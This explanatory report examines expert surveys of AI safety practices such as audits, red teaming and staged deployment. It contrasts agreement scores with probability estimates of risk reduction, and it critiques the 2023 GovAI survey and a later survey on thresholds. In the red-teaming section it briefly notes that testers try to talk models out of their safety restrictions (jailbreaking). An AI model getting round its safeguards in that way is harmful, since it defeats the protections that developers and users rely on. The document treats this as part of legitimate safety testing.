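# Agreement surveys and probability estimates of how AI safety practices change risk

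## What do the two kinds of survey ask?

A governance practice is a policy, process or organisational structure intended to reduce risk from AI. For example, a developer can let outsiders examine a model before its release, open it to a small group of users first, or check who its customers are. How much a given practice reduces risk is mostly unknown, so researchers ask experts. Some researchers ask how strongly the experts agree that developers should adopt the practice. Others ask for the probability of a harmful event with and without the practice, and treat the difference as its expected effect.

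Suppose an expert is surveyed about third-party audits, in which someone independent of the developer examines a powerful model before release. In an agreement survey, she rates how far she agrees that AI developers should commission such audits, and might tick "strongly agree". In a probability survey, she estimates the probability that an AI-assisted attack kills at least 10,000 people by the end of 2030, first if the law makes these audits mandatory and then if it does not. She might answer 1.5% and 2%.

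Her tick is a position on an ordered scale about what developers ought to do, while her two percentages estimate what would happen. Neither answer can be worked out from the other. Suppose a colleague writes 2% twice because he thinks audits would make no difference to this kind of attack. He may still strongly agree with them because they have other uses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for audits partly on the ground that investors and customers need independent information before they commit to an AI system. Another expert might expect audits to halve the risk but tick "somewhat disagree" because of the expense or the delay, or because she would spend the money on something else. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, accept that it has real costs and that these rise with the level of assurance.

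Legislators already have to decide about AI audits. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring leading AI companies to submit their safety commitments to outside auditors every year (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Policymakers, industry leaders and advocates have all called for independent assessment of AI (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Legislators may well have both agreement surveys and probability estimates from experts. What can they infer about risk reduction from each?

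### The agreement scale

An agreement scale is an ordered set of answers running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Survey researchers usually call it a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey about 50 practices, used five steps and gave each a number: −2 for "strongly disagree", −1 for "somewhat disagree", 0 for "neither agree nor disagree", 1 for "somewhat agree" and 2 for "strongly agree". Respondents could also answer "I don't know". The statement on audits read: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and an AGI lab is a company that has set out to build it.)

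Researchers summarize the answers to a statement as an agreement score, which is either the mean of the numbers or the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree. The two measures can rank practices differently. For example, if ten of twenty experts strongly agree with a statement about audits, eight somewhat agree and two strongly disagree, the share agreeing is 90% and the mean is 1.2. If fifteen strongly agree with a statement about another practice and five neither agree nor disagree, the share is lower, at 75%, but the mean is higher, at 1.5.

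Schuett and colleagues left "I don't know" answers out of the means but counted them as a separate category in the percentages. So if fifteen of twenty experts strongly agree and the other five answer "I don't know", the mean is 2.0, the highest possible score, but the share agreeing is 75%.

The answers have a natural order, but the numbers assigned to them are a convention. The step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" may not be as large as the step from "somewhat" to "strongly", yet a mean treats them as equal. The share avoids this assumption but loses the difference between mild and strong support. Neither summary measures risk. A score of 2 does not mean twice the protection of a score of 1, and the scale was not designed for that comparison. Schuett and colleagues wanted to find out which practices already had broad support among experts, as a step towards best practices and standards,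 so it made sense to ask what companies should do.

### Baseline risk, conditional forecasts and the risk shift

A probability question takes more setting up, because the researcher has to define an event precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, and has to fix a date or period. For example, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths.

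The baseline risk is the probability of the event by the stated date without the measure. Doctors use the term in the same sense. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* defines it in its glossary as the risk of an event without the experimental therapy. A conditional forecast is the probability of the event if a stated condition holds, here that the law requires audits. The risk shift is the change in probability that the expert attributes to the measure. The imaginary expert's baseline risk is 2% and conditional forecast with audits is 1.5%, so the risk shift is a fall of half a percentage point.

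There are two ways to express that fall:

- absolute reduction = baseline risk − risk with the measure
- relative reduction = absolute reduction ÷ baseline risk

The absolute reduction is the difference between two percentages, measured in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference as a proportion of the risk the expert started from. Both are needed because the same absolute reduction is a smaller relative reduction for an expert who started out far more worried.

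| | Baseline risk | Risk with audits | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 percentage points | 25% |
| Second expert | 20% | 15% | 5 percentage points | 25% |

The two experts agree on the proportion of the risk that audits would remove, but their estimates of the absolute reduction differ tenfold. With at least 10,000 deaths at stake, the first expert's answer implies at least 50 expected deaths avoided, and the second's at least 500. A policymaker weighing the audits' benefit against their cost needs the absolute figure. The relative figure on its own tends to impress people more than it should. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, a paper on teaching these ideas in health care, cites evidence that both laypeople and health professionals find a treatment's effect larger and more convincing in relative form than in absolute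 form.

The words "without the measure" in the definition of baseline risk matter because leaving them out of the question makes a measure look less effective than the expert believes it is. If a researcher asks only how probable the attack is by 2030, the first expert's answer averages over futures with and without mandatory audits. She thinks there is a 40% chance that legislators will make audits mandatory anyway, so her answer is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.8%. Subtracting her 1.5% estimate with audits gives a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, but she believes audits remove 0.5. The more likely a measure is to be adopted anyway, the more this comparison understates its effect.

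A forecast with no condition is of limited use to a decision-maker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of an event with a 20 percent chance, where the number is little guide to whether a particular course of action would change it. The paper recommends asking how a forecast changes under different choices. These conditions can be broad or narrow. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a broad one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several anonymous rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. They asked for probabilities in a business-as-usual scenario, where organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations, and again in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". The difference between the two answers reflects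 the expected effect of all the mitigations together. They did not ask which mitigations work, so readers cannot attribute any part of the difference to audits in particular.

### The practices that recur

A handful of practices come up again and again in these surveys, and their names cover more variety than one might expect.

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The auditor may verify a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, or evaluate the systems and practices more generally. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest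 the auditor can rule out significant deception. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits also differ in what they examine. The imaginary expert had in mind an audit of a model before its release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law requires a yearly audit of whether the company complies with its obligations, beginning on January 1, 2028. An expert could reasonably give the two kinds of audit different probabilities.

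In red teaming, people or automated systems play the attacker and search for weaknesses. For example, a red team might try to talk a model out of its safety restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking. The strength of red teaming is that attackers can adapt to the system they are testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access.

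Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model has particular harmful knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or manipulate people. They rely more on set tasks than red teaming does, which makes models easier to compare.

Staged deployment means releasing a model to a few users for a few applications, then widening access as confidence in its safety grows. A developer who sees misuse at an early stage can respond before widening access further.

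Customer screening means different things in the two studies. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, it is a "know-your-customer" check that an AI company makes before it lets someone use a powerful model. In the study by Williams and colleagues, companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids do the screening, to restrict access to the material for a weapon. They check both the customer and the order, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

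Audits, red teaming and capability evaluations mainly produce information. They reduce risk if somebody acts on the findings by fixing, delaying or not releasing the model, or if a company is more careful beforehand because it expects scrutiny. Staged deployment and customer screening work more directly, since they limit who can get access to something dangerous. Experts can agree that companies should commission audits without guessing how a company would respond to bad results, but they have to guess this to put a probability on an audit's effect.

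### Who the experts are, and why anyone asks them

No licence or exam certifies experts on AI risk. Schuett and colleagues approached people at AI companies, in academia and in civil society, mainly think tanks and nonprofits, and judged their expertise by their publications and roles. Williams and colleagues needed people who understood pathogens, so they recruited specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology. They also recruited superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on past forecasting questions, who may know little biology but have practice in estimating probabilities. Few people have the knowledge of all these groups. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports complaints that experts are scarce, that consulting them formally is expensive, and that too few understand both AI development and the fields in which the harm would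 occur.

Researchers survey experts because the alternatives are poor. In medicine, they can test a treatment by giving it to one group, withholding it from another, and comparing the outcomes. For AI risk management, Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well practices work in the real world "remains limited", partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses expert judgement because the links between what a model can do and the resulting harm are too complex to calculate directly, and notes that the nuclear power industry also uses expert judgement.

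Better reporting would be of limited help with the worst harms, because they are rare or have never happened. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and a very successful new measure cuts that to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to about 95%, so nobody could tell from such a decade whether the measure had worked. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do nothing, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the harm.

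## What have agreement surveys found?

Much of the evidence about which safety practices experts want from AI companies comes from a single survey. Schuett and colleagues, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ran it between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They sent 92 experts 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and nearly all of the 51 who replied agreed with nearly every statement.

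### Who answered, and what they rated

Schuett and colleagues selected the 92 people deliberately rather than at random. They chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and then added some people from outside those organisations. They also considered who was likely to be available and willing. The response rate of 55% is high for a survey of this kind, but the answers describe the views of a selected group and cannot be used to estimate what AI experts in general think.

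Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, and some belonged to more than one group. None reported working in government. Thirty-three let the researchers publish their names. Of these, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI, though the mix of labs may have been more balanced once the 18 anonymous respondents are included.

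Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from individual labs' existing and announced practices, researchers' proposals, and conversations with experts and colleagues. The statements ranged from information security to the make-up of the board, and most were a sentence long. Thirty were compulsory and 20 were optional, and 36 to 39 people answered each optional one. The median respondent took 11 minutes to complete the whole survey. Someone who rated all 50 statements in that time spent about 13 seconds on each, which is enough to register an attitude but not to work through a practice's likely effects. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents to give reasons for their ratings.

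### The 2023 results

The mean rating across all 50 practices was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each practice. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, and a majority strongly agreed with 28.

The table shows selected results from Schuett and colleagues, as percentages of the people who answered each item. "Don't know" answers count towards the percentages but not the means.

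| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 92 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 51 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 86 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.88 | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 84 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.80 | 51 |
| External red teaming | 82 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.76 | 51 |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 75 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.61 | 51 |
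| Customer screening | 45 | 42 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 1.35 | 38 |
| Staged deployment | 49 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 51 |
| Enterprise risk management | 27 | 29 | 12 | 6 | 25 | 1.00 | 51 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 25 | 47 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0.90 | 51 |
| Scrutiny by other labs | 18 | 41 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 0.72 | 39 |
| Avoiding capability jumps | 22 | 35 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 0.64 | 37 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 11 | 32 | 29 | 13 | 16 | 0.44 | 38 |

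The scores of the most popular practices are too close for their order to mean much. Audits, red teaming, risk assessments and capability evaluations each got agreement from 50 of the 51 respondents (98%). Red teaming scored slightly below audits because one person strongly disagreed with it. If that person had somewhat agreed instead, red teaming would have scored 1.82, above audits.

Forty-seven respondents agreed that labs should release powerful models in stages, and the same number agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Support for pausing was stronger, with 38 strongly agreeing compared with 25 for staged deployment, so its mean score was higher (1.61 compared with 1.33). Schuett and colleagues suspect that their statements about deployment were too general, since the right way to release a model may depend on the circumstances.

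Practices that would hold back a release or involve outsiders in it ranked lowest. The statement that labs "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models" drew the most disagreement, but more than three times as many people agreed as disagreed. Taken literally, it would stop a company from releasing a breakthrough. Notifying other labs before deployment was the only practice without majority support, at 42%, mostly because 45% either answered "neither agree nor disagree" or said they didn't know.

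Nearly all the experts (96%) agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other, for a mean of 1.72. Their doubts seem to have been about giving competitors notice before a launch, rather than about sharing information with them in general. Some may have thought advance notice undesirable and others unrealistic, and its score of 0.44 doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

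"Don't know" answers were most common for enterprise risk management, a framework for managing risk across a whole organisation, where 13 of 51 respondents gave that answer. Schuett and colleagues think many respondents did not know the term, or the two frameworks that the statement gave as examples. Among the 38 who gave an opinion, 76% agreed, compared with 57% of all 51 respondents. The "don't know" rate was also high for notifying people whom a model will harm (22%), scrutiny by other labs (18%), notifying other labs (16%) and information security standards (14%). Nobody answered "don't know" on audits or red teaming, though the survey did not specify what the auditors or red teams would examine.

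Respondents agreed almost unanimously on the listed practices, but they also suggested 50 others that they thought were missing. These included protection for whistleblowers, caps on model size, and a requirement that labs publicly predict how often harmful AI incidents will occur. Most ideas came from one person each, but several people raised the need to balance profits against benefits to society. Two suggested some form of internal review board, and two suggested a "merge-and-assist" clause, usually understood as a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead.

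### Did lab staff agree more than outsiders?

Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff were the most favourable group, with a mean of 1.54 over all the statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The difference between lab staff and each of the other groups was statistically significant. This may be surprising, since the labs would have to pay for the practices. Schuett and colleagues take it as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

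The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first is higher. With 25 lab staff and 13 academics there are 325 such pairs, so the test statistic cannot exceed 325. The published figure is 325,295, so the test must have treated each rating as a separate observation, although one person supplied up to 50 of them. People who rate one statement highly tend to rate others highly too, so 50 ratings from one academic provide much less evidence than one rating each from 50 academics.

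The survey's appendix gives each group's mean for every statement, and these means don't show the same gap either. Averaged over the 50 statements, they are 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. The appendix counts 11 academics and 11 people from civil society, while the main text counts 13 of each. That may explain some of the mismatch, but both count 25 lab staff. Until someone reconciles the two sets of figures, it is safer not to conclude that lab staff agreed more strongly than academics.

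On single statements, Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors. With groups this small, that is weak evidence that the sectors agreed. Some of the gaps were large:

| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
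| Scrutiny by other labs | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab staff were less supportive of pausing and of telling governments what they were doing, and more supportive of letting rival labs inspect their models. These may be real differences that the survey was too small to confirm. They may also be due to chance, since the widest gaps among 50 statements will include some that look meaningful even if the groups don't differ.

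### When experts disagreed: the thresholds survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale and got very different results. It asked experts about 98 statements on when AI companies should have to take extra precautions. The team came from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Every question was optional and many people dropped out partway through, so about 160 rated the first few statements and about 113 rated the last. About a quarter of the participants worked in the public sector, a much larger share than in 2023, and just over a fifth worked in the private sector, a smaller share than in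 2023.

A threshold here is a point, fixed in advance, above which a company needs to do more to reduce risk. The survey covered several types:

- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.
- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate for that.
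- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm.

In the 2023 survey, the lowest mean for any practice was 0.44. In the thresholds survey, the means ran from 1.56, for the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a company has exceeded a threshold, down to −1.43, for the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds. The score of −1.43 is also a kind of consensus, since it means that most experts rejected the idea. Schuett, Choi and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, which is how widely the answers spread around their mean. The statement that some thresholds should use training compute had the highest standard deviation, at 0.97, and a mean of 0.28.

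That spread is not large by the standards of the 2023 survey. The answers on avoiding capability jumps had a standard deviation of about 1.17, and a dozen of the 2023 statements had more spread than the most divisive one here. But in 2023 even the contested practices had a mean well above zero, so most of the variation was between strong and lukewarm support. A mean of 0.28 leaves much more room for both support and opposition.

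Part of the explanation is that some of the statements contradict each other. An expert could consistently agree that labs should do all 50 things on the 2023 list, but not that thresholds should be set by governments alone, by companies alone, and by panels of stakeholders. Participants favoured the panels (1.08), rejected governments alone (−0.42), and were neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together (−0.03).

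Agreement also depended on the details of a statement. Participants largely agreed that accredited third parties should check whether an AI system exceeds a threshold (mean 1.28). When the statement allowed "unaccredited or accredited" auditors to do it, the mean fell to 0.46 and the statement was one of the five most divisive. The 2023 statement about third-party audits, which scored 1.80, did not specify the auditors' credentials, so some of the 50 people who agreed with it may have pictured an accredited auditor and others may not have.

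Statements that required a company to stop divided people more than statements that required it to do something extra. Participants thought a company should add safeguards if a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.23). They agreed less that it should pause if it cannot provide adequate safeguards (0.83), and less still with the general idea of using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50). But they strongly favoured a pause if a model crosses a red line (1.27), which is hard to disagree with because red lines are unacceptable by definition. The 2023 statement on pausing was also hard to disagree with, because "sufficiently dangerous" lets each respondent imagine a danger that would justify a pause.

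The dispute over training compute was about whether it is a good measure of risk. Supporters said that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it, while critics said that companies can game the figure and that it goes out of date. Schuett, Choi and colleagues also held a public consultation with open questions and 45 participants. Twenty-five argued that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and nineteen thought it useful because it lets regulators examine a system before a company has built or released it. These positions are compatible, and participants in the expert survey largely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20).

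Private-sector participants differed from the others on some of these questions. They leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). They also opposed separate thresholds for open models, whose weights are widely available (−0.42 against 0.52), and were less keen on requiring companies to notify an independent public body when they exceed a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The groups seem to be small, since the private-sector means are all exact twelfths and the others exact thirty-thirds, which would fit groups of 12 and 33. With 98 statements to compare, some gaps will also look convincing by chance. Still, one might expect companies' representatives to be less enthusiastic about rules that would bind companies, and the lab staff in 2023 had also been lukewarm about notifying governments.

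Many participants had no opinion on questions about numbers. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, and 14% did not know whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold. Participants mostly agreed that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set (mean 1.23). The mean was 0.00 on whether this is a reason not to use risk thresholds in a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above the threshold. Many experts who readily say what companies should do evidently have doubts about putting a probability on the harm.

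### Has anyone repeated the 2023 survey?

Nobody appears to have put the 50 statements to experts a second time. *Noemi Dreksler*, GovAI's staff profile of one of the 2023 authors, lists later surveys of the public, AI researchers and local US policymakers, but no repeat of this one. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two reviewers assess the 2023 paper. One reviewer raised the possibility that safety-minded people were over-represented, and the summary, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, calls for a similar survey with more care over the sample and the questions.

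*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is the closest to a repeat of the 2023 survey. It reprints statements from the 2023 list but is about whether measures would be effective. Other recent surveys share the 2023 survey's format or its subject, but not both. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers what AI developers should do about the possibility that AI systems could have experiences of their own. Its statements include opposites, such as that developers should actively try to build such systems and that they should actively try to avoid building them, so nobody could sensibly agree with every statement.

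*Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts to rate areas of technical research, such as ways to monitor AI agents, rather than company practices. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs on AI safety and which arguments had changed their minds. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, published a survey of 350 experts on the future of AI. Their main concerns included regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over their regulators.

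The largest recent study to touch on developers' duties is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, with 272 experts. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the experts judged how responsible different actors, including developers, are for addressing each of 24 categories of risk. This question is close to asking what developers should do, but an expert can hold developers fully responsible for a risk without preferring one practice, such as audits, over another, such as staged deployment.

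A new survey might find less agreement, especially if it included experts from more countries. None of the 33 named respondents to the 2023 survey gave a Chinese affiliation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which methods are most promising for each risk, and predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". Unlike the 2023 survey, this question would force experts to choose between practices.

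The companies' safety commitments have also changed since 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that even the leaders in safety are retreating from earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. In 2023, 92% of the experts surveyed, about half of them lab staff, agreed that labs should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey has not been repeated, so we don't know how many of them still agree.

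## What does a high agreement score tell us about risk?

An expert who strongly agrees that companies should adopt a practice probably expects it to reduce risk. She may also think that it is cheap, fair and easy to carry out, or that any responsible company would do it. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so we can't tell how much each of these considerations contributed to the mean scores in their survey. A simple model of how people choose an answer shows how much information about risk is lost.

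### From an opinion to a tick

Suppose each respondent forms an overall impression of a practice, its net appeal:

net appeal = value of the expected risk reduction − cost + fairness + feasibility + professional norm

The professional norm is the respondent's sense that careful companies do this kind of thing. Fairness, feasibility and the norm can each be negative. The respondent compares the total with four fixed cut-points, which divide the range into the five answers on the agreement scale. For example, a total above 1.5 might lead to "strongly agree", one between 0.5 and 1.5 to "somewhat agree", one between −0.5 and 0.5 to "neither agree nor disagree", and so on.

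Now take two practices aimed at the same harmful event, which has a baseline risk of 10%. Practice A is nearly free and cuts the risk to 9.9%. It might be a public statement about how the company makes major decisions. Practice B is costly and cuts the risk to 7%. It might be a six-month delay before every major release. A typical respondent, who values each percentage point of risk reduction at one unit, sees them like this:

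| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the practice | 9.9% | 7% |
| Value of the risk reduction | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Cost | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Fairness, feasibility and norm | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Net appeal | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Answer | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree |

Twenty experts might all accept these risk figures but disagree about costs and other considerations. If 18 of them strongly agree with A and two somewhat agree, its mean score is 1.9. If eight strongly agree with B, nine somewhat agree, two neither agree nor disagree and one somewhat disagrees, its mean score is 1.2. A scores well above B, although all 20 experts believe that B reduces the risk 30 times as much.

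Real respondents also differ in their cut-points. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) point out in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that people first form a judgement and then translate it into a degree of agreement, and that they translate in different ways. Some take "strongly" to mean an extreme position, while others take it to mean certainty. An expert who is sure that audits help a little may therefore tick "strongly agree", while a colleague who suspects that they help enormously ticks "somewhat agree".

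### Size, order and packages

We can't work out the size of a risk reduction from an agreement score, because many combinations of benefit and cost produce the same answer. If practice B gave only a third as much protection, cutting the risk to 9%, but cost 0.5 units instead of 2.5, its net appeal would still be 1.3 and the typical respondent would still somewhat agree.

The order of the scores need not match the order of the effects, as A and B show. The two would match if the practices differed only in how much they reduce risk, but the 50 practices in the 2023 survey also differed greatly in other ways. "Military-grade" information security, good enough to defend against nation states, had a mean of 1.4, the same as having a chief risk officer, which takes one appointment. Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its safety policy, cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting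 AI models from theft. The report describes RAND's strictest standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". The experts may have thought that the appointment was easy and sensible, and that the security was valuable but very hard to achieve. This seems more likely than that they expected both to reduce risk equally.

Schuett and colleagues also explain some individual scores by factors that have little to do with risk. The statement on complying with information security standards scored 1.5, while the similarly worded one on enterprise risk management, a term that many respondents apparently didn't know, scored 1.0. The statement on API access, which lets customers use a model without getting a copy of it, used the soft wording "strongly consider", and Schuett and colleagues think its score of 1.2 might have been lower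 with firmer wording.

Adding agreement scores together doesn't show how much a set of practices reduces risk. Two practices like A have a combined score of 3.8 but cut the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, while practice B has a score of 1.2 and cuts it by 3 points. Even with good estimates for each practice, their combined effect would depend on how they interact. Suppose B and another practice, C, would each cut the risk from 10% to 7% if adopted alone. If they work independently, the two together leave a risk of 10% × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%. If both catch exactly the same dangerous models, the risk stays at 7%. Other practices do little alone, such as an audit at a company that has no plan for acting on the findings.

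Schuett and colleagues conclude that there is a consensus for "an entire portfolio" of practices, but their respondents rated each practice separately, and nobody asked them about the portfolio as a whole. Average support could be 85.2% even if every respondent rejected or doubted seven of the 50 practices, and then no one would have endorsed the full list. Someone who likes each practice may also think that all of them together cost too much. Even if there is a consensus that companies should adopt all 50, we can't estimate from it how much safer the world would be if they did.

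### The top of the scale

A ceiling effect is a loss of information when most answers are at the top of a scale. In the model, a practice with a net appeal of 1.6 and one with a net appeal of 16 both get "strongly agree". Risk assessment before deployment had a mean of 1.90 because 47 of the 51 respondents chose the highest answer. If all 51 had considered another practice ten times as valuable, its mean could have been only 0.10 higher.

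The crowding is worst among the most popular practices, which are the ones a company or regulator is most likely to be choosing between. The crowding would also hide changes over time. If the experts became much more worried about dangerous capabilities, the score for evaluating them could hardly rise from 1.88. Researchers could learn more by making people choose, for example by asking them to divide 100 points among ten practices. The points would still reflect cost and other considerations as well as risk reduction, but they would show differences between the most popular practices.

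### The tendency to agree

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Saris and colleagues report that more than a hundred studies have found it, and describe three explanations, each with some support. Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others defer to the researchers, assuming they believe the statements. A third group takes a shortcut, looking for reasons a statement might be true and stopping at the first one. The shortcut seems the most likely explanation in this survey because most respondents completed it so quickly.

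Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured the effect directly by putting 53 questions to thousands of people in the United States and China. They randomly gave each person either the original statement or its opposite. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the statement that he had not. Without acquiescence, the two versions should imply the same level of belief, but on many questions they didn't. In some cases the original wording overstated a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

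AI experts are probably much less prone to this. Hill and Roberts asked the public about rumours and economic statistics, often unfamiliar ones, and earlier research that they cite found more acquiescence among people with less education. The experts in the thresholds survey also readily rejected statements they disliked, such as the one that companies alone should set thresholds. But every statement in the 2023 survey said that labs should do more or take more care, so real support and a habit of agreeing would both have raised the scores, and there is no way to tell afterwards how much each contributed.

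If every respondent had the same slight bias towards agreeing, all the scores would rise but their order would not change. It would be a bigger problem if people agreed by default mainly when they were unsure, because that would raise the scores of unfamiliar practices the most. The "I don't know" option should have helped with this, and many respondents used it.

Hill and Roberts suggest correcting for this by asking both versions and averaging the results. Suppose 90% of one group agree that labs should commission audits, while in another group 20% agree that labs need not commission them and 80% disagree. If acquiescence inflates agreement equally in both groups, true support is about 85%, and the original wording overstated it by five points. Saris and colleagues favour replacing the agreement scale with answers that fit the question, such as "extremely important" to "not important at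 all". In experiments within a large European survey, they found that such questions produced much better data than agree/disagree questions on the same topics. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), however, argues that there is little evidence for this benefit.

Acquiescence can also affect probability questions. Hill and Roberts found it when they asked people how likely a statement was to be true. A researcher who asks only for the probability that audits will prevent an attack, and not for the probability that an attack will happen despite them, could run into the same problem.

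### Agreement in principle

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the general wording of their statements raised agreement, since each respondent could picture a version they liked. The statements also didn't specify when labs should act, and Schuett and colleagues accept that some respondents may have had the present in mind and others the period when AGI is close. Someone who thinks military-grade security would be a waste of money today could still agree that labs should have it eventually, and would get the same score as someone who wants it now.

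Most importantly for policy, the statements didn't mention the trade-offs of each practice. This was a central criticism in the two reviews that The Unjournal published in May 2025. The first reviewer wrote that the statements mostly captured agreement in principle, and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed product releases. A follow-up survey could test this by giving one group the original statement and another group the same statement with a three-month delay added. If support were 98% for the original statement but 60% with the delay, the original score would have depended as much on leaving out the delay as on the appeal of audits.

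The same reviewer worried that safety-minded people were over-represented. Schuett and colleagues had acknowledged that they probably favoured experts they knew of, and that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. A broader sample would better show what AI experts in general want, but it would not make the scores more informative about risk, because even a perfectly representative group would still weigh costs, norms and feasibility along with risk.

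The second reviewer suspected that part of the consensus could be labs approving of what labs do, because some of the statements came from labs' own practices. The results only partly fit this suspicion. Red teaming, which the three leading labs already did, scored 1.8. No lab seemed to have a board risk committee (1.4), a chief risk officer (1.4) or an internal audit team (1.3), and all three scored lower. But third-party audits also scored 1.8, even though OpenAI had then only announced plans for them and Schuett and colleagues could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

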